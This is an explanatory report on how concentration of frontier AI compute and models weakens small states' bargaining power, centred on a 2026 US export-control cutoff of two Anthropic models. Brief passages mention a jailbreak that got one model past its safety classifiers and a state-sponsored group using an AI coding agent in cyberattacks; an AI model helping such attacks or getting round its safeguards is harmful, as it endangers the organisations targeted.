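# Small States' Bargaining Power When Frontier AI Is Highly Concentrated

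## What is bargaining power, and how does dependence on frontier AI reduce it?

Bargaining power is a party's ability to get better terms in a deal than the other side would otherwise grant. Between a state and a foreign supplier, it affects prices, contract terms and sometimes the political concessions the state must make to keep its supply. It matters for artificial intelligence because a few firms in the United States and China build the most capable systems, and most other countries rent access to them. People in nearly 150 countries use AI, according to GZERO Media's *AI is global, but its powerhouses aren’t* (2026), while two countries largely control the infrastructure it runs on. Access benefits a country, but it also lets the supplier, and the government that regulates the supplier, threaten to cut it off.

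### Terms

A small state is a country with little weight in the markets it depends on. The usual cutoff is a population under about 10 million, also the informal ceiling for the Forum of Small States, a United Nations group that Singapore started in 1992. This cutoff is convenient but groups together very different countries. Switzerland and Togo each have roughly nine million people, but RSIS's *The Strategic Use of Artificial Intelligence by Small States* (2025), a commentary from a Singaporean school of international studies, points out that Switzerland hosts one of the world's most powerful supercomputers. Middle powers, such as France, Canada and South Korea, also do not build the leading systems, but they have far more money, engineers and customers than small states. Most writing on AI dependence is about middle powers.

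Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Compute means the specialized chips, data centers and electricity that developers use to train those systems (build them from data) and run them. A cloud service is computing that a customer rents over a network from someone else's data center. An open-weight model is one whose developer has published its trained parameters, so anyone with enough hardware can run it without relying on the developer.

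Small size is a greater disadvantage in training AI models than in running them. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, an essay on an OECD website, compares training a model to writing a book and running it to printing copies. A country of three million people needs few copies, but writing the book would cost it as much as it would cost Germany.

### Who holds the compute

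Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks the AI industry, estimated that in May 2025 the United States had about three-quarters of the performance of the world's AI chip clusters and China had 15%. The OECD essay gave almost the same shares for October 2025 and put Europe at 5%. These figures are the basis for the common statement that two countries hold nine-tenths of AI compute.

Newer data give a somewhat lower total. In October 2026, Epoch AI published estimates based on customs records, which its *Geopolitics of AI* summarizes. Since 2022, 72% of AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself, leaving about 18% for everyone else. The lower total doesn't necessarily mean that the two leaders have lost ground, because the 2025 estimate counted clusters that researchers could identify, while the 2026 one follows chips across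 borders. The American share of newly acquired compute reached 78% in the first half of 2026, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the same data.

All these numbers are uncertain, especially the Chinese ones. The dataset in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) covered only 10–20% of global AI supercomputer performance, though the paper describes the distribution as broadly representative. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats the Chinese figures as lower bounds. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers brought China the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips through 2025, roughly a third of the country's total, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Wu Hequan of the Chinese Academy of Engineering gives quite different shares, 46% for the United States and 21% for China (Li, *China’s share of global computing capacity likely to reach 30% by 2030*,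 2026), but these appear to cover computing of every kind.

Announced plans for AI data centers add up to 48.5 gigawatts of power capacity worldwide by 2030, according to *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (2026). The United States would have 73% of it, and the ten largest national markets together 93%. The more than 180 remaining countries, including most small states, would share about 3.4 gigawatts, roughly a tenth of the American total.

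Some of the AI compute located outside the United States belongs to American companies. Five American firms (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, by Epoch AI's count. Google alone holds about a quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, divide the AI supply chain into 14 layers and distinguish ownership from location throughout. Swiss-headquartered firms have links to nine positions in the chain, while production in Switzerland accounts for one. Vietnamese-headquartered firms have links to one position, while production in Vietnam accounts for four. Liu and Turobov stress that neither kind of link is enough to show government control.

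### Where a supplier can refuse

Suppose the tax office of a country of three million people uses a frontier model to read documents. One company designs the chips that the model runs on, and Nvidia's chips provide over 60% of the world's AI compute. The chips must then be manufactured, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that a single Taiwanese company, TSMC, fabricates almost every leading AI chip. A cloud firm installs the chips in a data center and rents them out. A developer runs its model on them and gives customers access through an online interface. Often a software company then builds the product that the tax office uses.

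Each of these firms can turn a customer away, and a government with legal authority over the firm can order it to. A chip already in a national data center keeps working after its maker stops selling, so an export ban hurts over years, as equipment ages and demand grows. A cloud firm or a model developer can close an account the same day. The American order of June 2026 applied to models, cutting off foreign access to two of them. Open weights end the dependence on the developer, since nobody can recall a published file, but the country still needs chips to run the model and somewhere to put them.

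One AI developer quoted in the RSIS commentary shares this worry, asking, "What if the Western powers decide to turn their models off?" The OECD essay describes a dilemma for mid-sized economies, which risk exploitation if they depend on others' AI and weakness if they hold back. It proposes that they pool their supercomputers and researchers as a way out. A country of a few million people faces the same dilemma but has much less to contribute.

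### Bargaining by fallbacks

The standard economic account of negotiation, which John Nash formalized in *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), starts from what each side has if the talks fail. Economists often call this fallback the outside option.

Suppose access to a frontier system is worth 10 a year to a state, its fallback (perhaps an older open-weight model) is worth 2, and serving the state costs the supplier nothing. A deal then creates 8 more in value than the fallback would. If the two sides split that gain equally, the state pays 4 and keeps 6. If the fallback were worth 8 instead, the deal would create only 2 more, and the state would pay 1 and keep 9. The better fallback leaves the state 3 a year better off, even though the state never uses it.

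A supplier's government might want something other than money, such as a vote at the United Nations, a ban on a rival's equipment or the withdrawal of a digital tax. In the example, the state would grant any demand that leaves it worse off by less than 8 rather than lose access.

This result depends heavily on the assumption that the two sides divide the gain equally. Large firms mostly post their prices and standard terms, and a customer with three million inhabitants can only accept or refuse them. If the supplier makes a single final offer, it can take nearly the whole gain, so the state pays almost 8 when its fallback is worth 2, and almost 2 when its fallback is worth 8. A state's size does not enter the calculation directly. Being small weakens a state's position because it leaves the state with a poor fallback and makes negotiating with it not worth anyone's time.

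The other assumption is that serving the customer costs the supplier nothing. Copying software is nearly free, but running a large model takes chips, and *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes chip production as the binding constraint on the growth of AI compute in 2026. Suppose another customer would pay 3 for the same capacity. With a fallback of 2, the state now pays 5.5, which is the 3 that the supplier gives up plus half of the remaining 5. With a fallback of 8, there is no deal, since the state would pay at most 2. When capacity is scarce, a good fallback still protects the state from a bad bargain, but the state may end up without a deal and have to use the fallback.

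A fallback also lowers the price more if it is already running, so a model that a ministry uses now is worth more in negotiations than one it could install next year. *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Ken Binmore, Ariel Rubinstein and Asher Wolinsky, 1986) distinguishes what a party receives during the talks from what it could get by leaving for good. An alternative available only by leaving affects the price only if it is better than what the party would get by staying. In the example, a state that receives nothing during the talks would split the full 10 and pay 5. An alternative worth 2 that it could get only by leaving would not change that, but one worth 8 would lower the price to 2. If the state uses the alternative throughout the talks, it pays 4 when the alternative is worth 2 and 1 when it is worth 8, as before.

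### Unequal gains as a source of power

In *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), the economist Albert Hirschman accepted that both sides gain from voluntary trade. But the gains can be unequal, and the side that would lose more if trade stopped has more reason to worry that it will. He distinguished two effects of trade on national power. The supply effect is the direct benefit of getting goods more cheaply or in greater quantity. The influence effect comes from the other side's fear of losing the trade.

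Hirschman's main case was Germany's trade with southeastern Europe in the 1930s. By 1938 Germany accounted for more than half of Bulgaria's trade, and Bulgaria for under two percent of Germany's, so Bulgaria depended on the trade far more than Germany did. Hirschman also saw that the influence works inside the smaller country, because the exporters and regions that depend on the trade advocate good relations with the larger partner.

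*Economic Power in International Trade* (Bhattathiripad and Veetil, 2026) uses data on trade among eighty economies and fifty industries to simulate a break in trade within each of the 3,160 pairs of countries. In the median pair, one country loses more than four times as much as the other, and the losses are nearly equal in only one pair in seven. The United States loses less than its partner in all 79 of its pairs, and China does in all but one. Canada and Mexico would each lose about a tenth of their economic activity in a break with the United States, which would lose about one percent or less.

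Size explains much of this, mostly because the same dollar loss is a smaller fraction of a larger economy, while the trade balance explains almost none of it. The model probably overstates the lasting damage, because it holds prices fixed and describes the short run, when buyers have had little time to adapt. Even so, Canada is a middle power with forty million people, and a state a tenth of that size is unlikely to do better against the same partner.

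### Hubs

Hirschman thought in terms of pairs of countries. In *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman argued that modern economic networks create another source of power, because so much traffic passes through a few central points. A state with authority over such a hub can cut others off, which Farrell and Newman call the chokepoint effect, and can watch what passes through, which they call the panopticon effect.

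Their leading example is SWIFT, the Belgian cooperative that carries messages between banks. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury obtained SWIFT records to trace terrorist money. In 2012, SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks under American and European pressure. In their account, a state with a hub on its territory also needs laws and agencies that can compel the companies that run it.

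Relying on foreign frontier AI, like relying on foreign cloud computing, exposes a small state to both cutoff and surveillance. Surveillance may be the less obvious risk, since a cutoff is at least visible when it happens. According to the OECD essay, a country that relies on foreign AI systems also relies on foreign law to protect its data. If a foreign ministry drafts its negotiating briefs on a model hosted abroad, another country's courts and agencies could, in principle, obtain them.

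### Measuring the gap

*A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) turns these ideas into a model that can be applied to data. The model has one dominant state, the hegemon, and three steps. First, every government sets taxes, subsidies or restrictions on what its own firms buy. Next, the hegemon makes each foreign firm a final offer, demanding that it pay the hegemon or change what it buys and from whom. A firm that refuses loses every input the hegemon controls. Finally, the firms accept or refuse, and production takes place.

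A firm accepts the hegemon's demands if complying leaves it at least as well off as going without the hegemon's inputs. The hegemon's power over the firm is the difference between how well the firm does with the inputs, before any demands, and how well it does without them. In the earlier example this difference is 8, and the hegemon takes all of it, unlike in the equal split. The hegemon can increase the difference by making its inputs more useful or by making the firm worse off without them. Cheap AI access for a small state's schools and ministries would increase it in the first way, whatever the supplier intends.

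The threat can cover more than AI. Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in *A Framework for Geoeconomics*, show that a hegemon does best by combining its threats, so that a target that refuses any one demand loses access to many things at once. Their example combines exclusion from dollar finance with a block on semiconductors. A hegemon can also target companies, which may comply against the wishes of their own government. A small state's main bank or telecom operator could therefore decide the outcome by complying before its ministers have acted.

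How large is the gap? Much depends on the supplier's share. Let a supplier provide a share *s* of a country's spending on some input, and let *e* be the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily buyers switch. At *e* = 5, a 1% rise in one supplier's relative price cuts the relative quantity that buyers take from it by about 5%. In the standard model of demand with a constant elasticity, losing the supplier multiplies the cost of the input by

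(1 − *s*)^(−1/(*e* − 1)).

Each supplier contributes to the value of the whole basket in proportion to its share, so losing a supplier with share *s* leaves only 1 − *s*. The exponent converts that loss into a higher effective price. When *e* is high, the remaining suppliers can easily replace the lost one and the exponent is small. As *e* falls towards 1, the exponent grows without limit.

Clayton and colleagues use the same expression, but their share refers to the country's *foreign* purchases of the input. Their full measure also lets the country fall back on home suppliers. The table shows both versions for *e* = 5. The second column uses their rule of thumb that substitution between home and foreign suppliers is half as easy as substitution among foreign ones.

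| Supplier's share of foreign purchases | Cost multiplier, no home suppliers | Cost multiplier, home suppliers provide half |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.19 | 1.08 |
| 85% | 1.61 | 1.22 |
| 95% | 2.11 | 1.32 |
| 99% | 3.16 | 1.42 |

In the first column, going from 50% to 85% raises the multiplier by 0.42, and going from 85% to 95% raises it by another 0.50. Domestic suppliers prevent much of the damage. Large countries tend to have them, but a country of a few million people usually has few or none in AI, which puts it close to the first column.

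The paper converts the rise in cost into power by weighting it by how much the input matters. Suppose, purely for illustration, that AI services make up 2% of what a country's firms spend on inputs. Under the paper's assumptions, losing a supplier that provides 95% of them, with no home alternative, would cut the firms' profits by about 6%, compared with 3.8% for an 85% supplier and 1.4% for a 50% one. Profits are roughly a fifth of income in the model, so the 6% loss comes to a little over 1% of national income. The hegemon could demand at most that much before refusing becomes the better choice.

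The elasticity of substitution is the least certain part of this estimate. Clayton and colleagues use 6 for goods and 1.78 for financial services, where good substitutes are hard to find. At a 95% share, an elasticity of 6 gives a multiplier of 1.82, while 1.78 gives about 47, at which point firms in practice stop using the input. A small state can therefore absorb a cutoff at some expense if frontier AI resembles manufactured goods, but can hardly hold out if it resembles payment systems. Which case applies depends partly on the frontier premium, the gap in usefulness between the best systems and the cheap alternatives, which changes with every release.

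The measure also assumes that firms have time to rearrange their purchases fully, so it understates the losses in the first weeks after a cutoff. It holds world prices fixed, which is reasonable when the target is small, and assumes a single hegemon, although the calculations also cover coalitions. It leaves out effects that pass through third countries. Finally, it infers a country's alternatives from its spending, which works badly for open-weight models. These are free to license, so a country could have a usable fallback that barely shows in its accounts.

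### Whose share counts

A country's exposure to an AI supplier depends on that supplier's share of the country's own use. The United States holds about 72% of the world's AI compute, but a country whose ministries, banks and hospitals all rent from two American cloud firms is at or near 100% dependent on American supply. The 28% of compute held elsewhere doesn't help it until a provider there is serving its customers. Conversely, a country that already ran a fifth of its own use on alternatives could have modest exposure even if American firms dominated the world market.

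Clayton and colleagues calculate that a coalition of the United States, the euro area, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and others has much more power than the United States alone. Spreading purchases between an American and a French provider offers little protection if both would join the same embargo. Singapore is rich and well run, and it buys a great deal from abroad. Among the countries that Clayton and colleagues chart using 2019 data, it ranks first or second in exposure to the United States, to China and to either one's coalition.

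Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026) argue in *Understanding Geoeconomics in a Volatile World*, a magazine article for the International Monetary Fund, that a rival provider with even a 10% market share lets a medium-sized economy resist much of a dominant power's coercion. This implies that a small amount of diversification brings most of the benefit. They point to Russia, which built a domestic payment system and connected to Chinese ones after 2014, and then felt the financial sanctions of 2022 less than many had expected.

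A country of three million could in one way switch providers more easily than Russia, because its total demand is small enough for a minor provider to meet. That provider would need spare chips, which can't be assumed in 2026. Russia's other remedy, building at home, would work less well for a small country. In the model, a home alternative improves as more domestic firms use it, and a small country has few firms.

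In the model's basic version, which assumes countries of equal size, if the hegemon will take the entire gain anyway, each country does best to abandon the hegemon's service and subsidize its own, and all of them end up poorer. But a small state with a weak home alternative would gain little by leaving, so it would more plausibly stay and meet the hegemon's demands. In the theory, it does better if the hegemon limits its demands on everyone to keep larger customers from leaving.

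### When small states win anyway

Small states sometimes prevail over large ones, so the capacity to inflict losses does not decide every dispute. Robert Keohane, an American political scientist, defined small powers in *Lilliputians' Dilemmas* (1969) as states whose leaders believe they can never have a significant effect on the international system, alone or in a small group. Yet Keohane's *The Big Influence of Small Allies* (1971) described how countries such as Portugal won concessions from the United States. They had something it wanted, often a military base, and they found American agencies and lobbies that shared their interest. Groups within a large state rarely all want the same thing. American cloud firms, for instance, have a commercial reason to argue against cutoffs, though any one small state accounts for only a small part of that reason.

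Peter Katzenstein's *Small States in World Markets* (1985) describes how Austria, Switzerland, the Low Countries and the Scandinavian states got by without leverage. They could not set the terms of world trade and did not try to shield themselves from it. They adapted quickly, and governments, employers and unions negotiated compensation for the people who lost out. A country that accepts the terms of AI supply as given could follow the same strategy, but it would need institutions that many poorer small states lack.

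William Mark Habeeb's *Power and Tactics in International Negotiation* (1988) comes closest to a general explanation. It separates a state's overall resources from its power on a particular issue, which depends on its alternatives, its commitment (how much it cares) and its control (how far it can get what it wants by acting alone). Iceland's fishing disputes with Britain are the classic case. Iceland had about 220,000 people and depended on fishing. In 1975 it claimed waters out to 200 miles. Its coast guard cut British trawlers' nets, and the government broke off diplomatic relations and threatened to close a NATO base. Britain, which cared far less about the fish, gave way in 1976.

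Caring more about the outcome helps a state that can hold out or act alone. Iceland could act alone because the fish were off its own coast and its boats could stop others from taking them. A small state buying frontier AI may well care more about access than the supplier cares about its business, but it has no comparable control. The more it needs the service, the worse its fallback, so caring more weakens its position when only the supplier can provide what it is asking for.

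Tom Long's *A Small State's Guide to Influence in World Politics* (2022) adds that a small state's chances depend on how far its preferences diverge from the large state's, how much attention the large state pays to the issue, and how united the large state's policymakers are. Washington now treats access to the very best models as a security question, and that attention hurts a small state's chances. Much of what a small state needs from its suppliers is not treated as a security question, such as notice before a suspension, time to move data out, prices fixed for several years, and decent support for a language with two million speakers. A supplier can grant such terms cheaply, and they may make a cutoff a nuisance rather than a crisis for the small state.

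## What happened when the United States cut off foreign access to frontier models in June 2026?

The United States had tried once before to decide which countries could have frontier AI. In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which tightened export controls on advanced chips and extended them for the first time to AI models. The rule divided countries into three groups. Eighteen allies could buy chips with few limits. Most other countries needed licenses and faced a national quota on processing power, according to the law firm Orrick's *New Export Controls on Advanced Computing Items and AI Model Weights* (2025). Countries under a US arms embargo, including China, could get almost nothing. The eighteen allies included the small states of Denmark, Finland, Ireland, New Zealand and Norway. Switzerland and Singapore, though wealthy, were placed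 in the middle group, as was Estonia, a NATO member.

For models, the rule covered the trained parameters, or weights. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, a trade law firm, explained that developers would need authorization to export the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 computational operations. Companies based in the United States and certain allied countries had an exception, and open-weight models were exempt. These controls did not apply to a foreign ministry using an American model over the internet, because the weights stay on the developer's servers.

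The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, after protests from industry and allies. The rule stayed in the regulations until November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), though some accounts call the 2025 announcement a rescission.

### A model for selected partners

The first limits on access in 2026 came from a company, Anthropic, the San Francisco developer of the Claude models. In early April it gave about 50 organizations access to Claude Mythos Preview but kept the model from the public because it could find flaws in software and write the code to exploit them. The partners, in a program named Project Glasswing, used the model to check their own software and found more than 10,000 serious flaws within weeks. On June 2 Anthropic added about 150 organizations in more than 15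 countries, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

Anthropic chose organizations by how much damage an attack on their code could do. For most of the new partners, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. By that measure, the power grid or tax office of a country of three million ranks low, even if an attack would badly hurt its citizens. A software company there could qualify if enough people abroad relied on its product.

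The Free Press Journal, an Indian newspaper, named seven of the new countries: India, Canada, Australia, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea. The smallest of them, Australia, has about 27 million people. Anthropic declined to name the participants, so the others may include a small state.

Small states did benefit indirectly. The reported partners included SWIFT and the settlement platform Euroclear, which banks in many small countries depend on, along with NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA. When SWIFT fixes a flaw, a Latvian bank is safer even if nobody in Latvia has used the model. The EU spent weeks negotiating ENISA's access but lost it within days, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

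### The letter of June 12

On June 9 Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Fable 5 went to the general public with strong safeguards, including classifiers, smaller AI systems that block dangerous requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Glasswing partners. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring a license before any foreign person could access either model, including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Officials gave the company 90 minutes to take the models down, according to Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026).

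Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described Fable 5 as a product deployed to hundreds of millions of people. The company's older models kept working.

The cutoff probably did little practical damage abroad. Fable 5 had been available for three days, too short a time for a ministry to build anything important on it, and users could fall back on a slightly older model from the same supplier. Cutting off a model that a health service had used for a year would have been much worse.

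### The legal basis

American export law covers information as well as goods. If a company reveals controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States, the law treats that as an export to the person's home country. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers these controls at the Commerce Department, can write general rules and invite public comment, or it can send a single company an "is-informed" letter that imposes a license requirement immediately. The bureau had already used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, as the law professor Alan Rozenshtein explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026).

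The department relied on two powers, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets it place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets it require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries of concern, such as China and Russia.

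The controls were new in both target and reach. The 2025 rule had covered weights, but the department now appeared to treat the model itself as controlled technology. It also treated the use of a model through an online interface as an export, although the bureau's advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, still on its website, had said that remote use of cloud software was not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives had passed a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to give the department authority over remote use, which suggests that legislators thought it had none. The department also applied a regulation about particular countries to every foreigner. It is hard to see how a risk of diversion to Chinese military intelligence justifies requiring a license for a hospital in Uruguay.

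Foreign customers could do very little about the cutoff. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) note in *Sovereign by necessity?* that businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning and had no contractual remedy. The department had addressed its letter to Anthropic alone, and supply contracts commonly excuse a seller who stops because the law requires it. The 2018 act also exempts most decisions under it from the ordinary rules for judicial review of government agencies, so challengers are left with narrower arguments, such as that the department exceeded its powers. One customer, Legion LegalTech, which used Fable 5 and had employees in Canada, made that argument in an American court. The department lifted the controls soon afterwards, which left little for the court to block.

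### The security case and the reply to it

David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, gave the government's side. He said a partner trusted by both the government and Anthropic had demonstrated a jailbreak, a way of prompting Fable 5 past its safeguards. The partner was reportedly Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with compute. Sacks called the result the "operability of a cyber weapon" and said Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model.

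There were good reasons to worry about misuse. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model, so only safeguards separate the public product from one that Anthropic considers better at exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic had also disclosed in November 2025 that a Chinese state-sponsored group used its coding agent against about thirty organizations, with the AI doing an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work.

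Anthropic replied that several weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, had found the same vulnerabilities in its tests, and that every model it tried could reproduce the jailbreak's single working exploit. Anthropic was defending its own product, but more than a hundred cybersecurity leaders made the same point in an open letter, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. CEPA, a Washington think tank, called the ban irrelevant to the real risks and thought doubts about the United States as a partner were justified.

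The critics seem right about this particular jailbreak. Their reply is weaker against the general worry, since Anthropic also expects someone to eventually find a jailbreak that opens up a whole class of harmful behavior. Even then, nationality would be a poor way to tell attackers from defenders. The order shut out allied security teams and foreign government institutes that test AI models for danger.

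Politics may have played a part too. Earlier in the year the Pentagon had labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, after the company refused to let its models be used for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth welcomed the June order, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict rival models of similar ability.

Theories of economic coercion assume that the dominant state wants something from its target. In June 2026 Washington asked nothing of foreign customers, so they had no concession to offer. A small state that had always voted with the United States would have lost access to Fable 5 at the same moment as one that had not.

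### Who moved Washington

By June 15, American security experts had published an open letter complaining that the government had "taken the best models away from defenders", according to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026).

That same week, allied leaders at the G7 summit in Évian-les-Bains, France, discussed an exemption for a limited number of "trusted partners", according to Reuters' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (2026). The Nightly's *Donald Trump and G7 leaders discuss AI access deal for trusted allies* reported that the talks were mainly with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, on the sidelines of the opening dinner, and that the partners could be countries or companies. President Emmanuel Macron of France, who also met the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, said on June 17 that he expected progress in the coming weeks.

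The EU appealed to mutual interest. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, said that the EU and the United States use each other's technology and have interconnected financial systems (The National, 2026). She added that Europe was becoming a leading market for industrial AI. These were reasons to restore access, but she made no public threat.

On June 26 the department made its first exception, allowing certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. More than 100 companies and institutions, all American, gained access, according to The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations* (2026). A Danish engineer at one of those companies could therefore use the model, while Denmark's cyber defenders could not.

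The department lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had meanwhile trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding. It had also promised the government early access to important new models for testing, faster warnings about jailbreaks, staff for joint research and a significant amount of compute. Mythos 5 was still available only to selected American organizations, and Anthropic was working with the government to extend access to partners abroad.

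The order of events suggests that Anthropic's concessions and American users mattered more than the allies. Lutnick said the government had spent the two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with US interests (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Both sides also had money at stake. Anthropic was preparing to go public, and Rozenshtein thought a long ban could shake confidence in the whole American AI industry. The G7 may have hastened the result, but Washington exempted no foreign government before it lifted the controls for everyone.

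Foreign customers were also lucky that Anthropic could not tell them apart from Americans. The order therefore hurt American companies as much as foreign ones, and the American companies had strong reason to complain. Greenberg Traurig, a law firm, warned businesses that they might need controls to stop foreign staff and affiliates from reaching a restricted model, even through internal tools. If developers and their customers build such controls, Washington could cut off only foreigners next time, and there would be much less pressure to restore access.

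No published account shows a small state winning access, an exemption or a promise of its own, or offering anything in return. No small state belongs to the G7. The Commission could speak for small EU members, but a country such as Uruguay or Singapore had no seat there, and the heads of AI companies had not flown in to meet its president. Small states all regained access to Fable 5 on July 1 anyway, either because others had pressed for it or because Anthropic had settled.

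### OpenAI's limited release

On June 26, the day of the first exception, OpenAI announced three new models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna. It had shown them to the government beforehand. At the government's request, it released them only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. OpenAI called this a short-term step and expected to make the models more widely available within weeks.

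The Commerce Department's letter gave Legion LegalTech an order it could challenge in court. In this case the government made a request and the company agreed, so a foreign customer had no order to challenge. The company also had nothing to withdraw, because the public had never had access to the models. A small state would notice such a delay only by comparing its own access with that of the chosen partners.

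### The rules by December 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI soon needed government approval for the lists of organizations that could use their restricted cybersecurity models, according to Constantin (2026) in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*, which cites CNBC. The White House said participation in the arrangement, called Gold Eagle, was voluntary, but CNBC's sources disagreed. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* that members at NATO's July summit in Ankara discussed access mostly outside the formal sessions, and that Washington was deciding which of them could use the most capable cyber models.

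On November 19 the Commerce Department formally removed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including the control on model weights. The replacement rule covers chips and the data centers that hold them. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the new rule is meant to close a loophole that let companies rent, in third countries, chips they may not import. Exporters now need a license to supply chips to a data center if they know it will provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China or other embargoed countries. The threshold is equivalent to roughly 750 Nvidia H100 chips.

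The new rule therefore contains no general limit on foreign use of American models. The June letter shows how quickly the department could impose one on a particular developer, and officials can influence who gets the most sensitive systems by approving partner lists. For Estonia this is better than the 2025 rule, which would have put it under a quota. Norway has lost its published place among the trusted countries and now has no formal status.

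Singapore fared worst among the small states. The November rule requires licenses to export advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, because the chips might be diverted to other countries. Qualifying companies with American headquarters are exempt, as long as the exporter reports the transactions. An American cloud firm can therefore equip a data center in Singapore more easily than a local rival can. Singapore can still get plenty of compute this way, but more of it will belong to companies that Washington can order to stop providing it.

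### Models that stay inside the companies

Developers may also choose not to sell their best systems to anyone. Mills (2026), drawing on more than two dozen sources, reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. An Anthropic mathematician used one of them to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years. Many employees no longer believe that companies can safely release the strongest models, and some want to keep future ones for internal use.

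Neither company has announced such a policy. OpenAI said that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe", though the company might slow down or hold back. Mills also describes a middle course in which outsiders would get products built with the models, for science or business, without direct access to the models.

This would put American and foreign customers in the same position, at least formally. The American government would still be better placed than any other, because Anthropic has promised it early access for testing. A small state could try to persuade Washington to lift an export control, perhaps with help from American firms that want its business. It would have a harder time persuading a developer to sell a model that the developer considers dangerous, and money would be of little use. The state could still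 buy the results, such as a drug or a software repair, but the company selling them would decide which problems to work on and in what order.

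## How did late industrializers learn from technology they did not control?

A small state can also try to learn how the technology works, so that it needs the supplier less. Even partial success leaves it better off if negotiations fail. In the 1960s South Korea, Taiwan and Singapore were far poorer than the West, and they later grew rich by making products that foreign companies had invented. Economists call this late industrialization, meaning industrial growth that starts from technology developed and owned elsewhere. They have long disagreed about whether it ends a country's dependence on the technology's owners.

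### Catching up or staying dependent

Gerschenkron's *Economic Backwardness in Historical Perspective* (1962) is the classic statement of the optimistic view. He accepted that Germany had broadly followed England's path but doubted that latecomers simply repeat the leaders' history. A latecomer can draw on a backlog of inventions and install the newest machinery without paying for the mistakes that led to it. The further behind it is, the larger the backlog and the faster it can grow. But it also lacks capital and experienced entrepreneurs, so some other institution has to make up for the shortage. Large banks did this in Germany, and the state did it in Russia.

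The pessimistic view came from Latin America. In *The Economic Development of Latin America and Its Principal Problems* (1950), the Argentine economist Raúl Prebisch divided the world into an industrial center and a periphery that sold it raw materials. Workers and firms in the center kept their productivity gains as higher wages and profits, while producers in the periphery passed theirs on as lower prices. The periphery therefore had to export ever more to buy the same machine. Prebisch recommended that it industrialize, but the new factories needed foreign machines, parts and licenses. Fernando Henrique Cardoso and Enzo Faletto, in *Dependency and Development in Latin America* (1969), called an economy dependent when it could not expand without capital goods and technology from the center. Local groups that profited from the foreign connection helped keep it in place.

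Cardoso and Faletto thought that dependent economies could grow, and the American sociologist Peter Evans explained how. His *Dependent Development* (1979) described an alliance in Brazil among multinational companies, the state and large local firms. Industry grew quickly because the multinationals wanted to sell in Brazil and the state could push them to produce more there. But the companies kept most of their research in their home countries, and Brazilian industry continued to rely on it.

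In the 1970s Japanese companies moved the assembly of cheap pocket calculators to Taiwanese firms. One of these firms, Jinbao, opened a factory in Thailand in 1990. *Escaping the periphery* (Wade, 2018) reports that the main components and the machines came from Japan and the managers from Taiwan, while Thailand provided the land and the less skilled workers. Japanese firms took most of the profit. Thailand's position fits Evans's description, while Taiwan had moved from assembling for others to running factories abroad in under twenty years.

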